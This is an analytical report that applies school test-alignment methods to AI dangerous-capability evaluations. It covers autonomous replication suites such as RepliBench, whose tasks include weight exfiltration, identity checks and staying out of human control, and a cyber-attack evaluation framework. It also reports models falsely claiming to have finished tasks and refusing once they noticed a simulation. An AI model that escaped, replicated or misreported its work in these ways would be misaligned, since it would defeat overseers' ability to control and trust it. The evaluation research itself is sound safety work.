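OpenAI's public statements have been less specific. In September 2026 it wrote of recursive self-improvement (RSI) that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. That statement is relevant to Critical but not to High. It doesn't fully settle whether models have reached Critical, because a company could produce new generations of models five times faster while people still directed the work.

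OpenAI's policy is to track a risk this closely only if it can build or adopt tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Somebody at OpenAI must have answered most of the questions above, at least roughly, to set indicative thresholds for self-improvement, but the framework doesn't include the answers.

### The case for general wording, and a reply

Anthropic makes the fullest case for leaving the tests unspecified. Its first policy relied on evaluations specified in advance, but in October 2024 it replaced these with a requirement to argue that a model is sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic explained that such evaluations might miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. At the same time, it dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer between current models and the thresholds because it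 couldn't yet justify a precise figure scientifically.

Publishing detailed tasks can also be risky. A list of the exact laboratory problems a model must solve could help someone who wants to make a weapon, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to withhold information for safety reasons. Published test questions can also end up in training data, and a developer that knows the questions can tune a model to do well or badly on them.

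Anthropic admits that flexibility has a drawback, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It hopes its recommendations will become more specific over time.

Most of these arguments are about test items, which a target description doesn't contain. NAEP publishes its level descriptions but withholds many of its questions. Nothing in the invented target description for self-improvement would help a model cheat. A developer that trained a model to complete one-day tasks with an hour's supervision would have given it the capability the description covers. If the tests have to change every few months, a stable description becomes more useful, because evaluators can check each new set of tasks against it.

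Descriptions of a boundary also go out of date. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research twice between February and July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". But Anthropic published the changes with its reasons, so readers could see what had changed. For biological weapons, a precise account of what separates a model just above the boundary from one just below might reveal which steps are hardest for an attacker.

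A developer could show such a sensitive description to outside reviewers instead of publishing it. Anthropic already has a procedure that would work for this. When a Risk Report covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits important information, external reviewers receive a nearly unredacted version and publish their comments on it.

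## Webb's method for checking a test against its standards

An outside reviewer who compares a test with a written description needs a procedure, because first impressions are unreliable. In *Criteria for Alignment of Expectations and Assessments in Mathematics and Science Education* (1997), Norman Webb reported that teachers in a large international study tended to accept tasks that resembled exercises in their own curriculum and to reject tasks that tested the same content in an unfamiliar form. Webb also found that American states matched tests to standards in several ways, such as writing the documents in sequence or hiring experts to review them, but lacked specific criteria for judging the match.

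Webb's monograph proposed twelve criteria, some as broad as fairness and the use of technology in classrooms. It graded agreement as full, acceptable or insufficient, without using numbers. In 1999 Webb set numerical cut-offs for four of the criteria. This produced a type of alignment study, a structured review in which trained raters match each task to the parts of a description and judge how demanding the task is. WestEd, an American education research organisation, has carried out such studies for more than 25 states and national organisations, largely with Webb's criteria, according to Bowzer and Dyke (2023).

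### What the raters do

Webb calls the broad areas of a subject "standards" and the skills within them "objectives". In their review of alignment methods, *Evaluating Alignment Between Curriculum, Assessment, and Instruction*, Martone and Sireci (2009) give the example of a grade 4 standard for number sense, which might include the objective of reading, writing, ordering and comparing numbers up to a million.

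Nowak (2005), in *Findings of an Alignment Study in Delaware Student Testing Program*, describes a typical study. Two groups of six or seven teachers, each led by an outside consultant, met for two days to examine the state's reading and writing tests. They worked in this order:

1. The raters learned four levels of demand, with examples of objectives and items at each level.
2. Each rater coded the demand level of every objective alone, and the group then agreed on one level for each.
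3. Each rater, again alone, gave every test item a demand level and matched it to one main objective and up to two others. Webb calls each match a "hit".
4. The organisers averaged the raters' codes and applied the criteria to each standard.
5. The raters discussed the quality of the items, the objectives and the procedure itself.

Raters have to agree about the objectives but not about the items. Nowak's reason is that an item's true level may lie between two raters' codes and one item may fit several objectives. But Webb, Herman and Webb found in *Alignment of Mathematics State-level Standards and Assessments* (2006) that raters often disagree about which objective an item tests, so averaging their codes can hide real confusion. Another drawback, which Martone and Sireci point out, is that a standard can get enough hits from items that the test's makers wrote for a different standard.

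### Four levels of demand

Webb calls demand level "depth of knowledge". The mathematics and science examples below come from Webb's summary, *Webb Alignment Criteria*, and the reading examples come from the Delaware study.

| Level | Mathematics and science | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recall | Apply a formula or follow a set procedure | Look up a word in a dictionary |
| 2. Skill or concept | Classify objects, or compare sets of data | Work out an unfamiliar word from its context |
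| 3. Strategic thinking | Draw a conclusion and support it with evidence | Describe how the author's purpose affects the reading of a text |
| 4. Extended thinking | Design and conduct an experiment | Show how texts from different cultures share a theme |

A task that takes longer isn't necessarily at a higher level. Webb's example is a pupil who measures the temperature of a river every day for a month and then draws a graph. The work is repetitive, so it counts as Level 2. A study of the same river that must account for several variables is Level 4.

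Raters also can't rely on the verb in an objective, because the same verb, such as "explain" or "describe", can belong to different levels depending on what the pupil has to explain or describe. Reading a simple graph is Level 2, but reading a complex graph is Level 3 if the pupil must first decide which of its features matter.

### The criteria and the reasons for their numbers

Categorical concurrence means that the test covers the same broad areas as the standards. Each standard needs at least six items. Webb arrived at six by estimating how consistently a short set of items would sort pupils into those who have mastered a standard and those who have not. He assumed that a single item has a reliability of 0.1 and that the cut score is the average score. The usual formula for lengthening a test then gives six items a reliability of

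(6 × 0.1) / (1 + 5 × 0.1) = 0.4

If scores follow a normal distribution, two equivalent six-item tests will classify a proportion of pupils the same way equal to

1/2 + arcsin(0.4)/π ≈ 0.63

This is the agreement of .63 that Webb reports. That is low, because two coin tosses would agree half the time. On the same assumptions, 80% agreement would take about 38 items. Webb adds that agreement rises to .77 if the cut score is one standard deviation above the average. But only about 16% of pupils would pass such a test, so even two unrelated tests would agree on about 73% of pupils. Six items may be enough to show that a test hasn't neglected a standard, but Nowak calls them "far from adequate" for reporting a separate score on it.

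Depth-of-knowledge consistency requires at least half of the items for a standard to be at or above the level of demand of the objectives they match. Webb reasoned that pupils usually need half marks or more to pass, so they would have to answer some items at the right level. Suppose a standard has six items, three of which are too easy. If the pass mark is four, a pupil who answers the three easy items correctly needs only one more, which is weak evidence of mastery. If the pass mark is three, a pupil can pass on the easy items alone. The rule also has no upper limit, and Forte notes that it would accept a test with many items more complex than the standards.

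Range-of-knowledge correspondence measures breadth and requires that at least half of the objectives in a standard each have at least one test item. Webb wanted to test pupils on about half of the content or more, and he treated all objectives as equally important.

Webb was stricter in 1997, when "acceptable" range meant that a test's specifications covered nearly all forms of each major idea. One of his examples was a Virginia standard that expected pupils to read bathymetric, geologic, topographic and weather maps. If each kind of map is a separate objective, a test with only weather and topographic maps now meets the criterion. If all four kinds belong to one objective, a single question about a weather map is enough, because one item covers an objective however broad it is. States can therefore improve their result by merging objectives, without changing the test.

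Balance of representation measures how evenly the hits fall across the objectives. The index is

1 − ½ Σ |1/O − Iₖ/H|

where O is the number of objectives with at least one hit, Iₖ is the number of hits on objective k, H is the total number of hits, and the sum runs over the objectives hit. A perfectly even spread scores 1, and the acceptable minimum is .7. (Andrew Porter's alignment index uses similar arithmetic to compare two whole distributions of content.)

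Suppose eight items fall on four objectives in the pattern 5, 1, 1, 1. An even share would be 0.25. The first objective has 0.625 of the items, which differs from an even share by 0.375. The others have 0.125 each, which differs by 0.125. The four differences add up to 0.75, and the index is 1 minus half of that, or 0.625. Webb would call the criterion "weakly met", his label for values between .6 and .7. He uses the same label when depth or range falls between 40% and 50%.

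The pattern 5, 1, 1, 1 is the most uneven way to spread eight items over four objectives, so no such test can fall below .6 and fail outright. The index also leaves out objectives with no hits, so if all eight items tested the same objective, the index would be a perfect 1.

The source-of-challenge criterion has no cut-off. Raters use it to flag items that are difficult for reasons unrelated to what they are meant to test, such as cultural bias or a need for specialised knowledge. In one mathematics item, pupils had to work out the pieces of fabric for a cylindrical sports bag, with an extra two centimetres around each piece for stitching. A pupil who understood cylinders could still get the item wrong because of the stitching allowance.

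### Two invented tests

The table shows an invented standard with eight objectives on data, and two invented tests of eight items each. The last two columns list the items' demand levels.

| Objective | Its level | Items in Test A | Items in Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a value from a bar chart | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Calculate a mean | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Make a line graph from a table | 2 | 2, 1 | 2 |
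| Compare two sets of data | 2 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Choose a type of chart and justify the choice | 3 | None | 2 |
| Explain why a sample might mislead | 3 | None | 2 |
| Defend a conclusion with evidence | 3 | None | 2 |
| Design and carry out a survey | 4 | None | 2 |

Test A passes all four checks. It has eight items, two more than the minimum. Five of the eight, or 62.5%, are at the level of their objectives. The test covers four of the eight objectives, which is exactly 50%, and its hits are spread evenly across those four, so the balance index is 1. Yet a pupil could get full marks without justifying a choice, questioning a sample, defending a conclusion or carrying out a survey.

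Test B has an item on every objective, so it scores 100% for range and 1 for balance. But only three of its eight items (37.5%) are at the level of their objectives. This is too low even for "weakly met", so Test B fails on depth of knowledge.

The depth-of-knowledge criterion is easier to meet when a test leaves out the demanding objectives, because raters compare each item only with the objective it matches. A test maker who wanted to pass would do better to drop the survey than to ask an easy question about it. Test B may not be a good test, since its questions on the harder objectives are too simple, but its failure at least makes that problem visible. A state that relied on the four verdicts for Test A would not learn that the demanding objectives were missing.

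In *Issues Related to Judging the Alignment of Curriculum Standards and Assessments* (2007), Webb described his cut-offs for acceptable alignment as "pragmatic decisions" and identified five unresolved issues, all concerning how much alignment is good enough. States can adopt stricter cut-offs, but any limit on the number of items also limits how many objectives a test can cover. Webb had suggested in 1997 that states could give different items to different pupils to cover more of a subject across a school or district, but according to Forte, federal guidance prohibited this. An AI model can attempt hundreds of tasks, so testing time is a much weaker reason for leaving out half a description than it is with pupils.

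Forte describes three repairs that several states and territories have used:

- Reviewers report the proportion of items that match any objective at all, because a test can have six items for every standard and still contain questions on unrelated material.
- They compare the average demand level of the items with the average level that the test's blueprint implies. (A blueprint is the plan that says how many items each part of the subject should get.)
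- They judge balance against the blueprint instead of assuming that every part deserves equal weight.

Comparing averages would reveal Test A's shortfall if its blueprint gave each objective one item. The intended average would be 19/8, or about 2.4, while Test A's items average only 9/8, or about 1.1. But if the blueprint gave two items to each of the first four objectives and none to the rest, the intended average would be 1.5, and most of the gap would disappear. Forte therefore warns that reviewers must check whether the blueprint itself is reasonable.

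### What studies of state tests found

Webb first applied the numerical criteria in 1999, to mathematics and science tests in four states. Martone and Sireci report that in mathematics, the items were evenly spread over the objectives they covered, but in every state at least a quarter of the standards had fewer than six items. The tests did worst on depth and range, because their items tended to be less demanding than the objectives and covered too few of them.

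Six years later, Delaware's tests showed almost the opposite pattern. The raters judged fourteen combinations of grade and standard. The tests met the depth criterion in twelve of them but fully met the balance criterion in only five. They met all four criteria in four combinations, all in grades 6, 7 and 9.

A pass on depth can be misleading. In grade 2, the test passed on depth for the standard on using literary knowledge because enough of its items were at the right level. But it had only five items for that standard, covered 14% of the objectives and had a balance index of .54, all of which were unacceptable. In grade 4, the test failed on depth for the writing standard, with only 31% of items at or above the right level. Nowak recommended adding more demanding writing prompts.

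Some of Delaware's verdicts depended on small differences. In grade 9, the test for one reading standard scored 41% on depth and was rated "weak", but 39% would have been unacceptable. In grade 7, another scored 48% on range and just missed a pass. The study also weighted items by their maximum score, from one point for a multiple-choice question to five for a writing prompt. This sensibly reflects how much each item matters to a pupil's result, but Webb derived the six-item minimum for separate items, and one five-point answer doesn't sample a pupil's knowledge as five questions do.

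A study from the Florida Department of Education gave better results. Six reviewers examined a fifty-item grade 5 mathematics test and found that it met all four criteria for four of its five standards. It was weak on depth and balance for the fifth standard, measurement. The test had an average of ten items per standard, so it could easily satisfy the six-item rule.

### The Achieve protocol

Achieve, a nonprofit organisation that helps American states raise their academic standards, rejected using cut-offs to decide whether a test matches its standards. It wrote in 2001 that "there is no mathematical formula for matching a test to standards" (quoted in Forte). Achieve uses some numbers, but it relies much more on discussion among experts, who write summaries of what they find.

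*Benchmarking and Alignment of Standards and Testing* (Rothman, Slattery and colleagues, 2002) explains the protocol. A senior reviewer first checks the blueprint, in which the test's makers say which objective each item tests. The reviewer moves wrongly placed items to a better objective and removes those that fit none. In some tests, a substantial share of the items were wrongly placed.

Reviewers then rate each item twice, once for whether its content matches the objective and once for whether the pupil has to do what the objective describes. A clear match scores 2. An item scores 1A if the objective is too broad for reviewers to be sure, 1B if the item tests only part of the objective, and 0 if the two don't match. For example, a multiple-choice question might ask whether a Walt Whitman poem is a sonnet, an epic, a lyric or a ballad. Its content scores 2 against the objective "identify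 major literary forms". Against an objective about analysing and synthesising information, its content scores 1A because the objective doesn't mention literary forms, and the required action scores 0 because the pupil only has to pick a label.

Reviewers then judge the test as a whole. They decide whether the items for each standard are challenging enough and emphasise the right content. They also calculate range, the fraction of objectives with at least one item. Achieve treats values from .50 to .66 as acceptable and values above .67 as good.

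Achieve had reviewed tests in more than ten states by 2002, and five allowed Rothman and colleagues to use their data. Most individual items matched their objectives well. The tests as wholes did much worse:

- In State A's mathematics tests, reviewers made 33 judgments about the level of challenge, one for each standard at each of three stages of schooling. They found the level appropriate in seven cases and too low in seventeen. In the other nine there were too few items to judge.
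- In State C's reading tests, reviewers did not find the level appropriate in any of nine cases. It was too low in seven.
- Average range in the five states ran from .27, for State A's elementary English tests, to 1.00, for State E's middle and high school mathematics tests.

Rothman and colleagues concluded that states tended to leave out or barely test their most challenging objectives. Five states that agreed to share their data aren't a random sample, and "appropriate" challenge is a matter of opinion. But Webb's 1999 study makes the finding more credible, because it used different raters and a different method and also found tests less demanding than their standards. Achieve's reviewers could see what was missing because they judged the set of items against the whole standard, which Webb's raters don't do when they code depth.

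Rothman and colleagues say that this kind of review takes many hours of skilled judges' time and that test makers often don't welcome the results. The review also depends on how clearly the standards are written. The items on State E's English tests got mostly intermediate ratings, and Rothman and colleagues suspected this was because the standards were too general for reviewers to tell what a good item would look like.

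## Autonomous replication: the definition and the task suites

Autonomous replication means that an AI system copies itself to new computers and keeps the copies running without human help. It is a good capability to try Webb's method on because researchers have divided it into named abilities and written tasks for them, much as a school standard has objectives and test items.

The group ARC Evals, which later became METR, published a definition in 2023. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called the capability "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has it to the extent that it can do all of these things by itself:

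- make money;
- use money or other resources to obtain more computing power;
- install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

The definition lists the parts but sets no minimum for how much money the system must make or how long it must survive while people try to stop it. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left out escape because they wanted the threshold to be useful even if someone had already stolen or leaked the weights, leaving the system with nothing to escape from.

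They thought autonomous replication mattered partly because it would undermine other tests. Evaluators normally test one copy of a model for a limited time. If a model could replicate, evaluators would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might achieve over several years.

### The twelve tasks of 2023

Kinniment and colleagues chose twelve tasks that they believed were easier than replication. They were fairly confident that any agent able to replicate in messy real conditions could do most or all of them, so an agent that failed most of them was probably below the threshold. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to two that the researchers considered nearly as hard as replication: carrying out a targeted phishing attack and extending a small model's context window. The researchers also varied the obstacles. For most tasks, they gave agents the accounts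 they needed, because agents often failed to create accounts and would otherwise have kept getting stuck at that step.

Four agents, built from versions of GPT-4 and Claude, attempted each task once. They completed nine of the 48 runs and partly completed three more. No agent completed any of the eight hardest tasks. Some got stuck in loops, and others invented results or misdiagnosed errors. The researchers concluded that all four agents were far from being able to replicate.

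That conclusion is reasonable for those agents, but the tasks match the definition poorly. None of the twelve requires an agent to make money, and the tasks that need rented computers come with an account. Six of the twelve test general skills such as looking up a fact or making a phone call. An agent that passed all twelve would not have demonstrated the first two abilities in the definition.

Kinniment and colleagues did not extend the result to the underlying models. The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI had trained it further for helpfulness and harmlessness, not for replication. They warned that better scaffolding or more training could produce much stronger agents, and that their tests couldn't rule out replication by the next generation of models.

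### From threshold to checkpoint

Anthropic made replication a capability threshold in September 2023, when its first policy required stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, for a model capable of "autonomous replication in the lab". The policy defined this capability as a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks that Anthropic had developed in consultation with ARC Evals. A model also met the threshold if extra training or better tools could bring it to that score for less than 1% of its original training cost.

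A threshold defined as a score on a task list matches its tasks by definition, but the tasks may not amount to "replication". Anthropic claimed only that they would reveal "early signs" of it. It thought a model at this level would be unlikely to survive in the real world or to get past even simple security around its own weights. It provisionally assigned real-world replication, in which a model gathers resources and avoids shutdown indefinitely, to the next level up.

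The cut score soon changed form. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), quotes the rule for Claude 3, under which a model reached the boundary by passing at least half the tasks with a success rate of 10% or more on each. A model that completes five of ten tasks one time in ten, and never completes the others, would meet this rule with an average success rate of 5%, a tenth of the 2023 figure. The newer rule is therefore more cautious, but IAPS objected that it was hard to relate to any amount of risk to society. Neither rule depends on which tasks the model passes, so a model could reach the boundary while failing every task for one essential ability.

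In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up its work on safeguards, but would no longer automatically require stronger ones. Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it came to understand the threats better. It now believed that these capabilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

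A commenter in the online discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* called the change unsettling and complained that Anthropic had not explained its reasoning or committed to any particular action. The criticism is only partly fair, because Anthropic had promised to specify the safeguards for automated AI research in more detail once a model reached the checkpoint, and aimed to have ASL-3 security at least nearly ready by then. The complaint about reasoning is stronger, because Anthropic gave its new conclusion without explaining what it had learned about the threat.

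The change also altered what the tests cover. Programming tasks don't test whether a model can earn money or avoid being shut down, although the ability to do several hours of programming may well be a precursor to replication, as Anthropic suggested. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has no separate threshold for replication. Its nearest entry concerns misaligned AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings.

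OpenAI placed replication among its "research categories" in April 2025, alongside long-range autonomy and sandbagging. The research categories cover capabilities that might lead to severe harm but don't yet meet the company's five criteria for close tracking. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already present without the AI system), and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement which criteria replication failed to meet. The company said it was still developing threat models and capability tests for the research categories, so measurability was probably one difficulty.

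### How RepliBench divides the problem

*RepliBench*, a more detailed test from the UK AI Security Institute, appeared the same year. It adapts fault tree analysis, in which engineers start with an accident and work backwards through the events that could cause it, until they reach events small enough to examine separately. The Institute started with successful replication, identified four capabilities it considered necessary, and divided each of them until every branch ended in something it could test.

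| Component | What the model must be able to do | Published examples of task families |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Extract its own weights from a controlled environment | Weight Exfiltration |
| Obtaining resources | Acquire money or computing power for new copies | AWS Signup, Pass KYC Check |
| Replicating onto compute | Deploy itself on new systems | Recursive Replication |
| Persistence | Keep its access and stay out of human control for extended periods | Command & Control |

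"KYC" stands for "know your customer", the identity checks financial companies carry out. There are twenty task families. The Institute's summary lists 65 individual tasks in the text and 86 in a caption.

The derivation lets readers trace each family back to a step in the threat model, which is hard to do with the twelve tasks of 2023. It also lets the Institute argue from the results that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, at least under its account of how replication would happen. The Institute does not claim that a model that passes every task can replicate.

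Even the claim about failure holds only if the model can't avoid the failed task. The Institute points out that a model unable to pass an identity check would struggle to use traditional financial services "without human enablers". A model with a willing accomplice, or one that could pay for everything in cryptocurrency, might not need to pass the check. Failure on the weight-extraction tasks also shows little about a model whose weights anyone can download. The 2023 definition handles that case better because it allows for the possibility that the weights may already be available.

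A fault tree can represent such alternatives because engineers mark whether an outcome requires every event below it (an "and" gate) or any one of them (an "or" gate).

### From under 5% to over 60%

The Institute tested seven leading models on RepliBench and concluded that none could yet perform every component. The best model scored above 50% on fifteen of the twenty task families, but on only nine when tested on their hardest variants. Each score is a "pass@10", the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time would score about 50%, since 1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.5.

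Models did well on tasks with clearly defined interfaces, such as choosing and renting a suitable computer. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but they failed the identity-check tasks completely. They also struggled to set up lasting copies from scratch and to get past the more realistic defences around model weights. The Institute expected newer models to score substantially higher on the identity checks.

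The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked a subset of eleven families over a longer period. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so later models may well score higher.

Models were still much better at obtaining money and computing power than at deploying copies and keeping access to them. An average can hide this pattern. If a model succeeds 90% of the time on seven task families and 10% on the other four, its average is 61%. But if the whole sequence requires even one of those four, the model can complete it at most 10% of the time.

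The Institute judged that models were unlikely to replicate under real-world conditions at the time. To do so, they would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected, and the RepliBench tasks are simplified versions of those actions. The Institute also found no evidence that models were attempting to replicate spontaneously.

### Webb's criteria applied to RepliBench

The coding below is only an illustration, based on RepliBench's published totals, component names and example families. A full alignment study would need trained raters and every task in the suite. Here, the four components stand in for Webb's standards, the abilities at the ends of the fault tree for objectives, and the families or individual tasks for test items.

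Webb asks for at least six items per standard, so four components need 24. RepliBench has twenty families, so if each family counts as one item, at least one component must fall short. If each of the 65 tasks counts instead, the average is about sixteen per component, and RepliBench could pass easily. But a family can contain variants of the same problem at different levels of difficulty, and sixteen such variants sample an ability less widely than sixteen unrelated tasks. Coverage is thinner in the subset that the Institute used for its trend figures, which has eleven families, so at most one component can have six.

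Depth is harder to judge from examples. Persistence is at Level 4 on Webb's scale, because staying out of human control for extended periods implies planning, watching for countermeasures and responding to them. In the Command & Control family, the model builds a system to a fixed specification. This may be difficult, but the model doesn't have to decide what to build, so Level 3 seems the highest defensible rating. AWS Signup is probably Level 2, well below what a model would need to find and keep a source of income. Recursive Replication comes closer to matching its component of the definition, since it tests whether a copy can make further copies. Five families are too few to show whether half of the suite's tasks are demanding enough, but they suggest that raters should look hardest at persistence and resources.

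Range, the share of objectives with at least one item, is necessarily 100%, because the Institute divided each capability until it reached something it could turn into a test. Any ability it overlooked or couldn't test would not appear among the objectives. A better check uses a description written by someone else. The 2023 definition contains five abilities if installation and self-improvement count separately. RepliBench's components cover making money, obtaining computing power and installing weights. They don't mention self-improvement or changing a failed strategy, though long tasks probably exercise the latter. Covering three of the five abilities gives a range of 60%, which meets Webb's minimum of half.

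The balance criterion rewards an even spread, which is the wrong aim for a suite meant to show that a model can't replicate. Suppose eight families test resources, six test weights, three test deployment and three test persistence. Webb's index, applied across the components, is 0.8, above the minimum of 0.7. But deployment and persistence, the two components on which models do worst, would have the fewest tests. An evaluator who hopes to rule out replication should concentrate on the step most likely to stop the model, and test it in many forms.

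Webb's raters also flag items that are difficult for irrelevant reasons, and they would find many in RepliBench. Some models took no action but claimed to have finished a task. Others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or skipped parts that seemed unethical. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues edited the agent's reply when it refused so that it would continue, because they wanted to measure ability rather than willingness. They did this ten times in one run, for about 6% of the agent's actions.

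Webb's demand levels can also mislead raters, because they describe what is complex for people. In one of the 2023 tasks, agents had to count the dogs in a picture. All four agents failed, although a small child can do this.

### Why six tasks aren't enough

Webb's minimum of six items comes from a calculation about how consistently short tests sort a population of pupils. An evaluator with one new model has no such population, so the calculation doesn't apply.

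It is more useful to calculate how high a model's true success rate could be after it has failed every task. Suppose the tasks are a random sample of everything a component might require, and the model attempts each one once. A model that would succeed on 39% of such tasks still has about a 5% chance of failing six in a row, so a model that fails all six may still have considerable ability. To limit the plausible success rate to 10% with the same confidence, an evaluator needs 29 failures in a row, because 0.9^29 is just under 5%.

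Repeating the same six tasks many times shows how reliable the model is on those tasks, but not how it would do on others. Real suites also aren't random samples, because their designers choose tasks that they can build, run safely and mark. These tasks may be easier or harder than the ones left out.

### From separate steps to the whole sequence

Replication differs from school testing mainly in that every step must succeed. A pupil can make up for weak geometry with strong algebra in a total score, but a system that obtains money and computers and then can't install itself has not replicated. The table assumes five necessary steps, equal success rates and independent attempts.

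| Success rate at each step | Whole sequence, one attempt per step | Whole sequence, up to three attempts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 72% |
| 80% | 33% | 96% |
| 95% | 77% | 99.9% |

A model that gets four-fifths of each component's tasks right may therefore complete the whole sequence only a third of the time. If it can safely try each step three times, it almost always succeeds. So evaluators need to know which mistakes a model can recover from. A rejected form may delay the model by only a few minutes, while an alarm that alerts a security team could end the attempt. Pass@10 is a sensible measure for steps the model can safely retry, but it greatly overstates success on steps where one mistake could end the attempt.

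Treating the steps as independent is also a guess. A model that is good at one step may tend to be good at the others, and an early shortcut may cause trouble later. With five steps at 80%, the chance of completing the sequence could be anywhere from 0%, if every run fails at exactly one step, to 80%, if all the failures occur in the same runs. Scores from separate tests of each step can't narrow that range.

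The tasks also leave out the work of joining the steps together. In the 2023 tests, agents that handed part of a job to another agent often failed to pass on essential information such as account details. RepliBench, like the earlier suite, supplies some of what a model would otherwise have to carry forward from the previous step. This makes it easier to find out which abilities are missing, since one failure doesn't hide later ones, but it removes a source of failure that a real system would face.

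Replication also differs from other multi-step tasks because each success creates another system that can try. A group of copies grows if each one produces, on average, more than one new copy before someone shuts it down. If an attempt succeeds 33% of the time and each copy manages four attempts, it produces about 1.3 new copies on average. If defenders cut this to two attempts, the average falls to 0.66 and the group dies out, even though the model is equally capable. A threshold for real-world replication would therefore have to specify the defences the model faces, which can't be inferred from a score on separate tasks.

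### Simulated services

For safety, the AI Security Institute ran RepliBench in a closed environment, simulating cloud providers, payment processors and other services where possible. A simulated service may be easier to use than the real one if it has no fraud team and its website never changes, but harder if it accepts only the approaches its designers anticipated. Models may also fail a task because they recognise the simulation and stop working.

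The 2023 tests used some real websites, where agents met obstacles that had little to do with the planned task. One agent gave up on a registration after a security check, and a human overseer ended another agent's browsing session when it reached a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. An agent replicating in the real world would face such obstacles too, but in a test they can hide a model's other abilities.

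With a provider's permission, evaluators could run a harmless registration task on both the real service and its simulation, and compare the success rates. That would indicate whether the simulation is too easy or too hard, at least for that step. Evaluators can't make the same comparison for a model that is trying to stay out of human control, because they can't safely release one. The Institute next plans to test the whole sequence in realistic security environments. As a first step, it is developing ControlArena, a simulation of an AI laboratory with realistic defences.

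## Comparing a cyber test suite with the stages of an attack

Webb's raters match each test item with an objective. Andrew Porter, an American education researcher, developed a method in which raters instead place the standards and the test on separate but identical grids, then compare the two. The method suits cyber attacks because security specialists already divide an attack into stages, so the same grid can describe both a threat model and a task suite.

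### Topics in rows, demand levels in columns

The grid, called a content matrix, comes from the Surveys of Enacted Curriculum, a set of tools for comparing standards, tests and teachers' lessons. *Common Core Standards* (Porter, McMaken and colleagues, 2010) describes the mathematics version, which has 1,085 cells, with 217 topics in rows and five demand levels in columns: memorising, performing procedures, demonstrating understanding, conjecturing or proving, and solving non-routine problems. Three to five trained analysts each place every objective or test item in one or more cells. The organisers turn each analyst's codes into proportions and average them across analysts, so each cell holds its share of the document's total emphasis.

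Porter published an index in 2002 for comparing two such matrices:

1 − ½ Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

Here xᵢ is one document's share in cell i, yᵢ is the other document's share in the same cell, and the sum runs over all cells. The index is 0 if the documents have nothing in common and 1 if their shares are identical. Adding up the smaller of the two shares in each cell gives the same result, which is the proportion of content the documents have in common.

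The index reveals the fault that Webb's criteria did not detect in Test A, the invented data test with no items on the four most demanding objectives. If the eight objectives count equally, Test A scores only .375. Test B, which covered every objective but mostly with easy items, gets the same score. A missing topic and a wrong demand level lower the index in the same way, so the overall figure doesn't show which fault a test has.

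Separate indices for topic and demand level can show where a test is misaligned. AIR's *The Validity of Measures of Alignment with State Standards*, a study of teachers' lessons, compares emphasis by topic, by demand level, and by each combination of the two. Test A scores .5 on topic and .375 on demand level, while Test B scores 1 and .5. Test B therefore covers the right topics in the right proportions, and its makers only need to write harder questions.

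### Three stages of an invented attack

Suppose a threat model has three stages, and analysts divide each into routine work, which follows a known procedure, and adaptive work, which requires the attacker to respond to an unfamiliar system. The shares below are invented.

| Stage and demand level | Threat model | Task suite | Suite minus threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target, routine | .05 | .40 | +.35 |
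| Studying the target, adaptive | .10 | .20 | +.10 |
| Breaking in, routine | .10 | .20 | +.10 |
| Breaking in, adaptive | .25 | .10 | −.15 |
| Staying hidden, routine | .10 | .10 | 0 |
| Staying hidden, adaptive | .40 | 0 | −.40 |

Ignoring the signs, the differences add up to 1.10. Half of that is .55, so the index is .45.

The shortfall of .55 comes from two cells, adaptive hiding (.40) and adaptive break-ins (.15). If the suite has twenty tasks, adding eight on adaptive hiding would raise the index to .68. An evaluator would learn much less from the index of .45 alone, because a suite with quite different gaps could have the same index.

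### Google DeepMind's fifty challenges

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, set out Google DeepMind's method for relating cyber tests to the stages of real attacks. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could make attacks much cheaper, by automating stages that used to need scarce experts or months of work. Their framework has four steps:

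1. Collect a "basket" of representative attacks, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure inflation. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyber attacks and chose seven types, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities.
2. Find the bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers the most time, money or skill.
3. Test whether a model can make those stages easier.
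4. Combine the results into a "cost differential score", which estimates how much the model could change the cost of an attack.

The researchers divided attacks into stages using the seven-part Cyberattack Chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin. To find bottlenecks, they studied a large set of breach reports and surveyed ten of Google's offensive security experts. The experts considered thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each stage, they estimated how many days a median-skilled Google security expert would need to replicate that stage without AI, plus any direct expenses. The researchers valued the days at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

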